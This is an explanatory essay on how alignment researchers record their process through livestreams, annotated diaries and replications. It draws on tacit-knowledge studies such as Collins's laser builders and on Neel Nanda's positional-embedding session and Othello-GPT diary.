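# Livestreams, annotated research logs and worked examples of alignment research

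## What these records are and why researchers make them

Alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, and to find out where they do not. Some of the work is experiments on trained systems, and some is mathematical or conceptual argument about systems that nobody has built yet. Like other scientists, alignment researchers mostly publish papers and essays that report what they found. A few also publish process records, which show how they did the work.

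Process records come in four kinds. A recorded session is a video of a researcher working and usually talking, either streamed live or posted afterwards. In *Real-Time Research Recording* (2022), Neel Nanda works through a small question about a neural network on camera. An annotated diary is written after a project and recounts its steps in order, explaining the researcher's choices. Nanda wrote one about a weekend's work on Othello-GPT, a network that other researchers had trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A public notebook contains notes that a researcher publishes during the work, before the outcome is known. *Updates on 2025/1/25* (2025) is an entry in one such notebook, with tentative thoughts on how to design an AI system that asks good research questions; it comes from general AI research rather than alignment. In a step-by-step replication, someone redoes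 a published result while recording and explaining each step. Matthew Rahtz's *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) came out of an attempt to redo an experiment in which OpenAI and DeepMind trained a program on human feedback instead of an ordinary reward signal.

Researchers make these records for different reasons. Nanda hoped to show how long things take and how often they go wrong. Rahtz had seen people recommend reproducing papers as a way to get better at machine learning, and wanted the practice. *Transformer Circuit Videos* records the early thinking of researchers who try to reverse-engineer neural networks. They made the videos for colleagues at other institutions, much as they might have presented the work at a group meeting.

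Nanda's recording and diary both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. A language model is a network that takes in a stretch of text and gives a score to each possible next piece. In the usual design, as AI Engineer describes it, the model converts the text into lists of numbers and then transforms those lists repeatedly, in rounds called layers. A neuron is a single unit within a layer that takes in many numbers and outputs one. An activation is a number the network computes on the way from input to output, such as one neuron's output for a particular sentence. Training sets the model's parameters, the constants that specify the transformations. In ordinary use, the parameters stay fixed while the activations change with each new input, so a researcher can vary the input and see which activations change.

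### What a paper leaves out

A paper follows the order of its argument, which is rarely the order of the work. The Othello project, for example, was also written up as a formal paper. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) begins with a general question about how such models represent their decisions. It notes that earlier work pointed to a complicated, nonlinear encoding of the board, then gives evidence for a simpler one, which appears when each square is described by whether it holds "my colour" or the opponent's. A reader learns from that summary that the change of description mattered, but has to go to the diary to find out how the idea arose, what the researchers had tried before and how many hours it took.

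The classic complaint about this way of writing is a BBC talk by the Nobel laureate biologist Peter Medawar, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* Medawar (1964) argued that it is, because it "misrepresents the processes of thought" behind the work, but he made clear that he was not alleging false facts or mistaken interpretations. In the standard biology paper of the time, the author wrote the results section as if they had taken in the facts with no ideas already in mind, then pretended in the discussion section to wonder whether the facts meant anything.

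Medawar traced the format to the theory, which he attributed chiefly to John Stuart Mill, that general truths grow out of unprejudiced observation. He thought this was false because all observation is biased by what the observer has seen before, discovering an idea is a different process from proving it, and particular facts can't establish with certainty a generalisation that goes beyond them. In practice, a scientist starts with an expectation, which determines which observations are relevant and which experiments are worth doing. An author who leaves out the expectation therefore leaves out the reason for the work described in the rest of the paper.

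Medawar argued from experience in the talk and conceded that he was exaggerating somewhat. He asked only that papers open with the discussion and that scientists admit they arrive at hypotheses by guesswork. He did not call for them to publish dead ends or working hours. Many machine learning papers already put the main idea first, so his complaint about order applies less to them. His view of discovery is more relevant to process records. He held that there is no logically rigorous method for devising hypotheses, and he cited the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell, who said that nobody can give universal rules for discovery. If that is right, an essay of advice on how to have good ideas will always be missing something.

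### Tacit knowledge and the laser builders

The missing part is usually called tacit knowledge, which is skill that its holder can use but cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he started from the premise that "we can know more than we can tell". In a passage reproduced in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, he describes an apprentice who watches and imitates a master and unconsciously picks up the rules of the art, including rules that the master does not know. But the apprentice has to trust the master's methods before being able to say why they work, and presumably acquires some bad habits the same way.

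The sociologist Harry Collins found a case in which an outsider could check whether such knowledge had passed from one group to another. According to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins was looking for a master's thesis topic in 1970, wandered around the University of Essex's laboratories, and ended up writing about a group trying to copy a new type of laser. This was the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced it early that year, after two years of secrecy. It was neither large nor expensive. The equipment cost perhaps £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Success was easy to recognise because the laser either worked or did not.

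In the summer of 1971, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser, and interviewed members of each (*The TEA Set*, 1974). Later interviews covered the five North American laboratories where the technique had come from. Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded learned through visits and telephone calls to a laboratory with a working laser, or through people who moved between the two. Of the twelve knowledge transfers Collins mapped, four involved someone moving between laboratories. Go-betweens did not help unless they had built the device themselves. Two respondents described failing to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made one.

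The written instructions lacked some details that nobody had recognised as important. One laboratory's success depended on the inductance of a transformer, which people then thought insignificant, and a member of the Canadian laboratory recognised its role only because of previous experience. In another case, the instructions put the emphasis in the wrong place. A source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One group found the job impossible, but a second British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both had complete success. Collins estimated that the misunderstanding wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

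Other gaps were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. British universities that saw one another as competitors politely answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing that the visitors did not know to ask about.

So the study supports a weaker claim than the one people often take from it. Secrecy is not evidence that a skill is hard to put into words, and the banister rail arguably suggests the opposite, since one sentence saying that rough shapes would do might have saved the six months. Collins also conceded that the case was unusually suitable, because the field was so new that few of its skills had become part of a physicist's ordinary training, and because much of the knowledge was built into visible apparatus. Alignment researchers who work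 in software have an advantage over the laser builders because they can publish all their code for strangers to run, though the code doesn't show why its author ran that experiment and not another.

Collins separated these causes in a later study. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, defined tacit knowledge broadly, as whatever scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot set out, or have not set out, in formulas, diagrams or instructions. That takes in five different things:

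- concealed knowledge, which the expert keeps back or the journal has no room for;
- mismatched salience, where expert and learner attend to different variables, so that the expert does not see what needs saying and the learner does not know what to ask;
- ostensive knowledge, which takes pointing, demonstrating or feeling to get across;
- unrecognised knowledge, where the expert does something that matters without realising that it matters;
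- uncognised knowledge, such as the ability to form a correct sentence in one's native language, which people exercise without knowing how.

The case behind the list concerned the quality factor of sapphire, a measure of how long a crystal rings after something sets it vibrating. A Moscow group had reported very high values for about 20 years, but nobody in the West could reproduce them until the summer of 1999, when a Glasgow University group succeeded after an exchange of visits. The Glasgow physicists picked up several tricks, including how to grease the thread that held the crystal, but they said that most of all they had learned patience. They had previously been tempted to accept a figure if a morning's runs kept giving it, while their Russian visitor would make tiny adjustments for days before believing such a result.

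Collins therefore proposed that authors state how long a result took and how many attempts it needed, both the first time and now. The sample statement in his article gives about 17 months and 165 runs for the first success, and about seven runs for each new sample after that. Such a note would take a few lines. Collins says authors leave it out because, under the current conventions of scientific writing, admitting difficulty looks like weakness.

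### The case for showing the work, and the case against

If research skill passes through personal contact, few people can acquire it, because few can get into the right laboratory. In *The YouTube Revolution in Knowledge Transfer* (2019), the writer Samo Burja argues that cheap cameras, broadband, search engines and portable screens together let learners use online video to "partially replicate the master-apprentice relationship" without meeting the master. His main example is Julius Yego, a Kenyan javelin thrower who could not find a coach and instead studied YouTube recordings of the Norwegian Olympian Andreas Thorkildsen, taking detailed notes and imitating the movements. Yego won the world championship in 2015 and an Olympic silver medal in 2016. Burja extends the point to science, where video might capture knowledge that experimenters do not realize they have.

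One champion is weak evidence, since nobody has counted the throwers who watched the same recordings without success. A javelin throw fits Burja's description of tacit knowledge that is "visually apparent", but a researcher deciding what to try next looks like a person sitting at a keyboard. A recording can capture that decision only if the researcher says it aloud. In Collins's account, mismatched salience goes away when expert and learner watch each other work, but the person on a recording never sees the viewer's mistakes. Andy Matuschak is more pessimistic than Burja. In his public note *Domains involving tacit knowledge often rely on apprenticeship*, he writes that people can learn many skills from explainer videos or books, but that it is hard to learn to be a good researcher that way. Explainer videos are not process records, though, so the two positions may be compatible.

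The opposing view is that good explanation can put most of a skill into words, and that raw process wastes the reader's time. Collins's own work lends this some support. As a science matures, its practitioners notice knowledge they had been using without recognising it and write it down, so others can learn it without visiting them. The interpretability videos from Transformer Circuits fit this pattern. Their makers asked viewers to expect errors, and later noted that more polished work had superseded the first couple. Someone who wants the ideas should presumably read the polished version. A researcher can also state in a page a lesson drawn from ten projects, while someone who watches a two-hour session sees only one case and has to guess which parts of it generalise.

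This disagreement matters most for research taste, the judgment a researcher uses to choose problems and experiments and to decide when to give up. Small differences in taste compound over a project. Suppose a project has five decision points and a bad choice at any of them makes it fail. A researcher who chooses well 90% of the time will finish 59% of such projects, while one who chooses well 70% of the time will finish 17%. Taste may also be more than one skill. *Updates on 2025/1/25* separates taste in questions from taste in solving them, and suggests that good taste in questions might be much harder to build into a machine.

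An essay can tell newcomers not to give up too early, but it has trouble conveying how much persistence is enough. In the sapphire study, Collins observed that we have no exact language for how much care a task needs, and the Glasgow group had to see days of such care before they changed their own habits. A process record might give learners that sense of degree for research taste, or it might give them only the pleasant feeling of having watched an expert. The open questions are whether a record of research conveys judgment that an essay of advice leaves out and, if so, whether learners pick it up. Direct evidence from alignment research is thin and mostly anecdotal, so much of the argument has to rest on experiments on learning from examples in other fields.

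## Recording a working session

Experts leave out a great deal when they describe their methods afterwards, so such descriptions are a poor substitute for recording researchers at work. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts in the Teaching of Procedural Skills* (2014), Sullivan and colleagues measured how much experts omit. They filmed three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They then interviewed those three and three other surgeons using cognitive task analysis, a structured method in which the interviewer goes through a task step by step and presses for the decisions behind it. They compiled a master list of 46 steps from the interviews and checked the lesson transcripts against it.

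On average, the teachers left out 51% of the 27 actions on the list, 71% of the 14 points of clinical knowledge and 73% of the 5 decisions. In the interviews, the surgeons described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% after questioning. These figures are rough, since they come from three teachers and only five decisions. The list also includes only what some surgeon put into words, so the real gap may be larger. The surgeons were being filmed when they left those decisions out, so filming alone may not solve the problem.

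A recording adds evidence that does not depend on the expert's awareness. *Thoughts Beyond Words* (Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks, 1993) describes a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier gave people a puzzle and then a hint that seemed accidental. People who had built up the solution step by step could report the hint and how it helped, but those who said the solution had come in a flash gave no sign of having noticed any hint. An interviewer relying on the second group's memory would have missed what led them to the answer, but a film of the session would have shown it.

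### Nanda's transformer without positions

The best-known recorded session in alignment research, which Nanda posted in November 2022, investigates a question about transformers, the usual design for language models. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention moves information between positions in a text. Nanda explained in a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, that each token, or piece of text, has a key describing the information it can provide and a query describing the information it needs. The network matches queries to keys, but the key of token 15 has no built-in relationship to the key of token 16, so attention alone cannot detect that they are neighbours. Designers usually solve this by adding positional embeddings, lists of numbers that encode each token's position.

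Nanda trained a toy transformer without positional embeddings to output the token immediately before each position. This task is very easy when the model is given positions. A two-layer network learned to do it without them by deriving the positions internally, even though that looks impossible.

The model could work out positions because of causal attention, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, so later positions see more of the text. Suppose the text opens with a distinctive marker and the first layer averages everything visible at each position. The marker makes up all of the average at position 1, half at position 2 and a third at position 3, so its share reveals the position. The second layer could then use that information to attend one position back. The signal weakens further along, and the marker's share falls by only about 0.0004 between positions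 50 and 51. This is only the simplest possible mechanism, but it fits a viewer called MadHatter's observation that, at the end of the video, fairly clean positional information seemed to be coming out of the first layer. Another commenter guessed that the method would fail without causal attention, and Nanda agreed, because every position would then look the same.

The question was small but real. The interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy pointed out in the comments that an earlier paper had found the same effect across different architectures and datasets, which Nanda had not known when making the video. More than two years later, researchers were still proposing explanations for it. One explanation is that a later position averages over more inputs, so its numbers vary less. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) proposes another, that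 nearby positions draw on almost the same inputs and so end up with similar embeddings, which could in principle let a network reconstruct the order.

A paper on the result would probably have left out the worst part of the session, when Nanda's loss kept spiking. Loss measures how wrong the network's predictions are, and training is supposed to lower it. Looking into the spikes took 15 minutes, about 15% of the video, which runs 1 hour 38 minutes according to a listing headed *Real-Time Research Walkthrough*.

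MadHatter worked out the likely cause from the code. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the network's parameters. Researchers often start with a low rate and raise it gradually. Here it was meant to reach its full value over the first 100 steps and then stay level, which requires multiplying the full rate by the smaller of 1 and the step count divided by 100. Nanda had written "max" instead of "min", so the program used the larger. The multiplier stayed at 1 for the first 100 steps and then grew without limit, reaching 10 at step 1,000 and 50 at step 5,000. This explains why training behaved well for a while before it went wrong. MadHatter changed the one word, ran Nanda's notebook again and got a much smoother curve.

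Anyone who has trained a network will recognise the experience, but it is useful for newcomers to see that a successful researcher can spend a quarter of an hour on a bug involving a three-letter word. The timing of the failure was a clue, because it pointed to something that changed during training. It is hard to learn to notice such clues from a general warning to check one's code.

### Which problem to record

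Nanda did not present the session as typical. Nanda chose a "small, self-contained toy question" because it would make a good example to record, and would not have published the session if it had been too much of a mess. The recording therefore leaves out much of what a learner might want to see of research taste, because Nanda had settled on the problem before recording began and a failed session might never have appeared. Nanda also used the session to test and demonstrate EasyTransformer, a software library that Nanda was writing at the time.

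Secrecy further limits what researchers can stream. *Streaming Science on Twitch*, a proposal by a researcher who does technical alignment work on language models, warns that company secrets and the fear of competitors publishing first would push streamers towards less important projects, with different code and tools from the ones they normally use. But it also lists plenty of ordinary work that a researcher could show, including reading papers, building small tools, exploring experimental results and running quick checks before a long training run. The checks seem especially worth recording, since the proposal describes them as very useful and often non-obvious. Without them, a researcher may find out only at the end that the whole run has failed.

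The pace of the work also matters. In the interview with The Inside View, Nanda described three ways of working: trying to confirm a hypothesis, trying to break it, and exploring a confusing system. Exploration had produced what felt like Nanda's biggest insights. It is also the easiest to film, provided that each experiment finishes quickly; there is much less to show when an experiment trains a large model for a week. In a guide for newcomers, *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), Nanda recommends the recordings to demonstrate the exploring mindset and the right speed, which is a new plot every few minutes, or faster when the experiments allow it. Many readers will not know what working at that rate feels like until they see someone do it.

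Nanda kept recording after 2022. By the time of the 2023 interview, the channel had seven hours of research sessions, and Nanda had another 16 hours unreleased. The *Real-Time Research Walkthrough* listing includes a two-part session of nearly five hours on the network components that copy information from one place to another, and a session of about two and a half hours on how a one-layer language model keeps track of brackets.

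Few other alignment researchers seem to have done the same. When Nanda updated the guide in September 2025, the walkthroughs it recommended were still Nanda's own. The streaming proposal is modeled on *Handmade Hero*, a long-running series from outside the field in which a programmer builds a video game on camera. Mathematics has a few examples, such as Timothy Gowers's videos of himself working on problems. Most of the available evidence on the format therefore comes from one researcher's sessions in one branch of alignment. That branch is well suited to the format because much of the work consists of short experiments on a screen.

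### Live or posted later

Andy Matuschak, whose doubts about learning research from explainer videos came up earlier, has tried streaming his own work. His public note *Could streaming help convey tacit knowledge?* describes three long sessions: writing to understand his disagreement with a book, reading a review paper, and building a detailed interface prototype. None was alignment research, but the first two are close to a conceptual researcher's daily work.

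Matuschak was pleasantly surprised by how well he concentrated. He worked for more than five hours without drifting or having to pull his attention back, as he normally does. Nanda had a similar experience and called it a great productivity hack to announce a research session on Zoom, record it and invite people to watch. Both liked the format enough to do it more than once, so their experience may not hold for everybody. Still, better concentration gives researchers a selfish reason to record, which might matter more than the wish to teach.

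A live audience can also help with the work. Users of Lean, a programming language for writing computer-checkable proofs, discussed this in the Lean community's chat archive (2025). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had very much appreciated viewers' suggestions during his own livestreams. Another user had found someone else's stream "very painful to watch" because he could see the solutions but couldn't post a comment. If MadHatter had been watching Nanda live, the 15 minutes might have been cut to two. That would have helped the research but arguably made the recording less useful, since later viewers would have seen less of how Nanda behaves when confused.

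Live video is harder to follow for viewers who join late. Matuschak spent the first 20 minutes of his five-hour session on context and motivation, and anyone who joined after that would have got much less out of the rest. He wondered whether it would be better to post screen captures instead.

Posting recordings later lets the researcher drop the sessions that go badly. Announcing a live session commits the researcher to showing it before knowing how it will turn out, so a series of live sessions gives a fairer picture of how often research fails, which is part of what Nanda wanted to show. The Zoom sessions were a reasonable compromise, with a small live audience and a recording for everyone else, but most of the recorded hours were still unpublished in 2023. Nanda attributed this to not having got around to posting them, rather than to their quality.

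Matuschak also had a hazy sense of performing, which he considered certainly bad because he needs to feel free of social expectations to try things that are hard or weird or that he doesn't understand. He was also wary of the small reward of having a video to show at the end of the day, when his real projects take far longer to produce anything. Researchers who study medical diagnosis recognise a related problem. In *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, doctors talked through diagnostic problems by telephone while a researcher listened. The paper notes as a limitation that the listener's presence might have encouraged socially desirable answers, though it did not measure this effect. It seems plausible that a researcher with an audience will avoid an experiment that looks stupid but would have worked.

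### How much to say aloud

Matuschak thought his videos would be "massively less useful" without narration, but he found narration taxing. He could not think through a problem while describing it, so when he got stuck he had to alternate between thinking and talking. Explaining a confusion sometimes cleared it up, but some thoughts were too unformed for words, and he felt that trying to make them clear could damage them.

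Psychologists have tested whether talking changes how well people think, because many of their experiments rely on people thinking aloud. The largest review, *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* by Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), pooled 94 comparisons between people who talked during a task and people who did it in silence, with nearly 3,500 participants. When people just said what was passing through their minds, the effect on performance was indistinguishable from zero (a correlation of −0.03). People asked to explain their thoughts did better than the silent groups. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, which summarises these findings, adds that the effect of plain thinking aloud may depend on the task.

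These experiments offer only limited reassurance about narrating research to an audience. A researcher doing so is mostly explaining, as Matuschak was when he tried to make his thoughts clear to strangers, and explaining is the kind of talk that does change performance. It usually improves it, which helps the researcher but slightly misleads viewers, who may be watching someone work more carefully than they would alone. Most of the tasks in such experiments are also short and have known answers, whereas Matuschak was worried about problems that might leave him stuck for hours or weeks.

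The experiments by Schooler and colleagues come closer to his complaint. They used insight problems, which are puzzles well within an ordinary person's ability, but on which people tend to get stuck before the answer suddenly comes to them. In one, a boy's father dies in a car accident, and the boy's doctor then says, "This child is my son!" Solvers make no progress until they realize that the doctor is the boy's mother.

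In the first experiment, the psychologists interrupted people partway through such problems and had some describe their strategies so far while others did something unrelated. Those who described their strategies later solved significantly fewer problems. The second experiment got the same result and ruled out the possibility that the others had just benefited from a break. The third is the most relevant to recording, because people talked while they worked and nobody told them to explain anything. Talking impaired their performance on insight problems but not on other problems. In the fourth experiment, talking still impaired performance when the instructions encouraged people to consider alternative approaches.

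Schooler and colleagues suggest that talking favours the part of problem solving that is easy to put into words, handling information already in mind, and may crowd out the memory search that brings up unexpected ideas. They also re-examined two 1973 experiments that others had cited as evidence that talking was harmless. People had solved 24% of the insight problems while thinking aloud and 44% in silence. The figures came from separate experiments that differed in other ways, so the comparison proves little, but it hardly supports the claim that talking has no effect.

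Later work has not settled whether thinking aloud hinders insight. An analysis of three classic insight puzzles found no sign that it does. In another experiment, people who thought aloud were behind until after the midpoint of the time allowed, but had caught up by the end. If that pattern holds, talking delays insight more than it prevents it. Even a delay could matter on camera, because someone who quits early will miss some of the ideas that come late. Matuschak felt pressure while streaming to get unstuck much sooner than usual, by giving up or changing strategy.

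The evidence gives little reason to worry about most of a session like Nanda's, because writing code, choosing a plot and hunting for a bug are mostly step-by-step problems, which talking does not impair. Narration is more likely to interfere when progress depends on seeing the problem differently, as it did when the Othello researchers began to describe the board in terms of "my colour" and the opponent's.

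Research taste raises a separate difficulty, because it consists partly of preferences that come before any reasons. Schooler and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who tasted and rated strawberry jams agreed quite well with professional tasters. People who first wrote down reasons for their preferences agreed little with the professionals, apparently because they overweighted whatever was easy to describe. Choosing experiments is very different from rating jam, and researchers do have to defend their choices to colleagues. But if the comparison holds at all, a researcher who justifies each choice of experiment on camera may pick the one that is easiest to justify.

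Narration also slows the work down. MeasuringU's *10 Key Takeaways from the Latest Research on Thinking Aloud* suggests that thinking aloud adds about 20% to task time in tests of websites and software. If narration slowed research by the same proportion, Nanda's 98 minutes would have taken about 82 in silence. The difference matters little to a viewer who wants to know whether such a question takes two hours or two weeks.

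A sensible policy would be to talk through the routine work, go quiet when stuck, and explain the important decisions afterwards while watching the recording. Having someone else there to ask questions would help, since the surgeons described 50% more steps once an interviewer pressed them. Nanda also found company useful because talking through a paper alone took much more effort than doing it with someone else, and was much easier to put off.

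Garrett Baker, a viewer who otherwise praised Nanda's recording, complained that when the coding assistant Copilot filled in some code, Nanda didn't explain what it had done or why it was what Nanda wanted. Nanda routinely explained code written by hand, and wondered whether to turn Copilot off. Turning it off would make the session easier to follow but less like real work, and learners need to be able to judge whether suggested code is right. The more code the assistant writes, the more of the expert's judgment goes into accepting or rejecting its suggestions, which the expert can do in a second without saying anything.

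### What to cut and what to publish with it

Some editing is harmless, such as cutting the time spent waiting on a progress bar. According to the streaming proposal, a good deal of research would be boring to watch, including sorting data and reformatting plots. If a researcher cuts a 40-minute training run and puts the elapsed time on the screen, the viewer still knows how long the work took. But cutting the 15 minutes on the loss spikes would undermine one of Nanda's reasons for making the recording, which was to show what being confused looks like.

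It would be a mistake to cut the silences from a recording, even though many video editing programs can do it automatically. In a 1937 study that Schooler and colleagues cite, the psychologist Helen Durkin asked people to talk while they solved insight problems and noticed that they usually went quiet just before the solution came. Removing every pause would remove those moments and make the researcher seem to talk smoothly from one good idea to the next. A pause shows viewers when the researcher was thinking and for how long, though not what they were thinking.

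The video should come with its code, as Nanda's does; his post links to a notebook that anyone can run. Without the notebook, MadHatter could still have suspected the learning rate, but would have found it harder to rerun the training and check. The code also needs a note of its software versions, especially when the session relies on a library that is still changing, as Nanda's did. EasyTransformer has since become TransformerLens, and without that note, a viewer following along years later may spend the first hour on errors unrelated to the research.

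The accompanying text should also give the background that Matuschak spent 20 minutes on: what the question is, why it seemed worth asking and what the researcher already knew. In his post, Nanda states the question in a couple of sentences and is frank about how the problem was chosen. The text is also worth updating later with what viewers find. In this case, that would mean adding the max and min correction and the earlier paper Conmy mentioned, which viewers can now discover only by reading the comments.

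Timestamps take little effort to add and make a long video much easier to use, but a list of topics such as "training" or "plots" loses most of that benefit. It would be more useful to mark decision points, such as where the loss first spikes, where the researcher drops one explanation for another, and where the first layer's output starts to look like positions. Matuschak asked how much insight a stream delivers per minute and suspected it was very little. A viewer who can go straight to six decisions in a 98-minute recording, and watch the few minutes before each one, gets much more insight per minute.

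## Writing an annotated diary of a finished project

A researcher who writes a diary after a project can fit days of work into a few pages and doesn't have to think and talk at the same time. The drawback is that the writer already knows how the project ended. Nanda's 2023 diary of the Othello-GPT project is a good example of both. It covers about 20 hours of work, and readers can compare it with a technical post and a formal paper on the same result.

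### The puzzle

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs on the far side of the board, and the same disc can flip many times in a game, so reconstructing the position from a list of moves takes some work.

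In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network had to predict the next square played from only the sequence of earlier ones. Its top choice was illegal just 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the training data excluded all games starting with one particular move, out of four possible openings.

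They then looked for the board inside the network using probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. The simplest kind is a linear probe. For each square, it computes one weighted sum of the activations for "black", one for "white" and one for "empty", then picks the option with the highest total. A linear probe can do little computing of its own, so if it succeeds, the network had probably already computed the answer. A nonlinear probe is more powerful because an extra layer lets it combine activations in more complicated ways, but its success is harder to interpret.

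The linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, while the best nonlinear probes missed only 1.7%. Li and colleagues also used the nonlinear probes to adjust the network's activations step by step until the probes' output showed a different board. The network then predicted moves that were legal on that board. It seemed to keep track of the position but store it in some nonlinear form.

Nanda explains why this bothered him in the technical post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. His best guess was that networks store each feature as a direction, so a weighted sum of activations can recover it. If that was wrong, reverse-engineering networks would be much harder. He was also wary of such powerful techniques, because a strong enough probe could work out the board from the moves by itself. But the successful edits were real evidence for the nonlinear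 reading, and he thought either reading could be right.

### Twenty hours of decisions

Nanda knew nothing about Othello, so he began by playing against a program for 30 to 60 minutes. He then wrote code to turn lists of moves into boards and threw out awkward games, such as those where a player had to pass. He loaded 4.5 million games but later thought 10,000 would have been more than enough.

His one concrete research idea was to work out how one of the nonlinear probes worked, but that seemed like a pain. Instead, he measured how much each layer contributed directly to the network's final scores, because those scores are easy to understand, with one for each possible move. A researcher can estimate each layer's share because every layer adds its output to a running total, and the network computes its scores from the final total. The network has eight layers, numbered from 0, and each has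 an attention part and a block of neurons. The neurons in layers 5 and 6 and the attention in layer 7 contributed the most.

From this, Nanda knew where to look but not what to look for. He expected attention to be easier to understand than neurons, so he plotted which earlier moves each attention head (one of the units that carry out attention) drew on. He made no progress, partly because he didn't know how to think about a sequence of past moves. Some heads attended only to every other move. In the diary, he calls this his first hint of the answer and admits he missed it.

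His next choice was activation patching. This technique needs two inputs that differ in one detail and lead to different outputs. The researcher runs the network on both, then runs it on the second input again while overwriting one chosen activation with its value from the first run. If the output moves back towards the first answer, that activation carries some of the information about the detail. A common way to express the result is

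recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where "clean" is the output on the first input, "corrupted" is the output on the second, and "patched" is the output after the swap. If a move scores 10 in the clean run, 2 in the corrupted run and 8 after patching, the recovery is 6/8, or 75%.

Nanda wanted two games with similar boards and a few different moves, to help him trace how the network worked out the position. This was hard to arrange because changing one move can disrupt everything after it, so he settled for changing only the last move. He took the first 30 moves of an arbitrary game and replaced the final one, H0, with G0 (he numbers from zero), which made C0 illegal as the next move. He could then patch activations and see how the score for C0 changed. He admits that this was very niche, but he preferred a deep understanding of something specific to a broad aim with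 no obvious starting point.

Patching whole layers showed that the neurons in layers 0, 5 and 6 mattered a lot and that he could ignore much of the rest. He looked at attention patterns once more and still saw nothing, though he can now see alternating bands in those plots as well. Comparing the neurons' direct effects on C0 worked much better, narrowing roughly 16,000 neurons to about ten that he needed to understand.

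He then digressed to look at neurons in general, lost momentum and returned to patching. Patching every neuron separately would have been too slow, so he chose those whose activations differed most between the two games. He first put corrupted values into the clean run and found that no single neuron was necessary. When he then put clean values into the corrupted run, one neuron, L5N1393 (number 1,393 in layer 5), recovered 75% of the effect on its own.

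If Nanda had stopped after the first test, he might have wrongly concluded that individual neurons hardly mattered. Li and colleagues had trained the network with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backups to develop. In a network with backups, a neuron can be sufficient to produce an effect without being necessary for it.

He dropped his other plans and studied the neuron L5N1393. For a while he traced how it affected the later layers, but he guessed that part of what he saw was a backup mechanism and decided it wasn't very interesting. He then looked at what made the neuron active. His impulse was to run the network on tens of thousands of games and collect the strongest examples, but he already had activations for 3,000 moves, so he took the top 30.

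Nanda averaged the boards from those 30 moves in three ways: by whether each square was occupied, by whether its disc was black or white, and by whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The third average showed that in every case the opponent had a disc on D1 and the player to move had one on E2. C0, D1 and E2 lie on a diagonal, so a new disc on C0 would trap the one on D1. The neuron was detecting one of the patterns that make C0 a legal move. The average by color didn't reveal this pattern because D1 was black in some of the examples and white in others.

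A few other neurons also made more sense this way. Nanda then wrote in his notes, "Omg idea! Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based". The network predicts moves for both players, so if it records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, the same record stands for black on one turn and white on the next.

| | Disc belongs to the player to move | Disc belongs to the opponent |
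|---|---|---|
| Black to move | black | white |
| White to move | white | black |

A linear probe trained to classify squares by colour on every turn can't use this record to tell black from white, because the same activations mean black half the time and white the other half. It can still detect empty squares. About 53% of the squares in the data were empty, so a probe that classified all of those correctly and guessed the colour of the rest would get about 23.5% wrong. The linear probes that Li and colleagues trained on this network did only slightly better, getting between 20.4% and 23.1% wrong. A nonlinear probe can use whose turn it is to swap the colours, and Nanda suspects that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes had learned to do this.

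Nanda's instinct was to check the idea properly by examining many more neurons, but he decided to train a linear probe at once. He wanted to be decisive and pursue ideas that would matter a lot if true, and he was also late for work. He had never trained a probe before. To avoid writing code to relabel the boards, he trained separate probes on odd and even moves. He chose layer 6 because it was late enough to feel safe. He guessed the training settings, and the first long run worked.

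The decision was hasty but good. Looking at more neurons would mostly have given him more of the same evidence, whereas the probe could have proved him wrong. If the idea had been mistaken, accuracy on odd moves alone should have stayed near 80%, but it was almost perfect.

### What the diary adds to the paper

The paper is the better source for judging whether the result is true, because Nanda and colleagues gave much stronger evidence for it there. Nanda thought his attempts to edit the network were the weakest part of the original project, since he had tried only a few cases and had to adjust the strength of the edit by hand. For the paper, Andrew Lee ran the experiment on 1,000 test cases. Without an edit, the network's predictions had an average of 2.7 errors compared with the legal moves on the altered board. Adding a single linear direction to the activations cut this to 0.10, about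 the same as the 0.12 from Li and colleagues' more complicated method.

But the paper doesn't mention L5N1393 or the one changed move. It uses the alternating attention heads as supporting evidence, in a short passage reporting that some heads attend only to the current player's past moves and others only to the opponent's. The diary shows an experienced researcher looking at these heads twice without seeing why they mattered. A learner who is stuck may find the diary's account more useful, and probably more comforting.

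The diary also records that Nanda spent about four hours, a fifth of the project, on attractive plots and the bugs in their animations. He still thinks good plots were valuable, especially one that showed the network's scores on a picture of the board, but says much less effort would have been enough. He also notes which of his choices came from impatience or tiredness, details that few people would put in a methods section.

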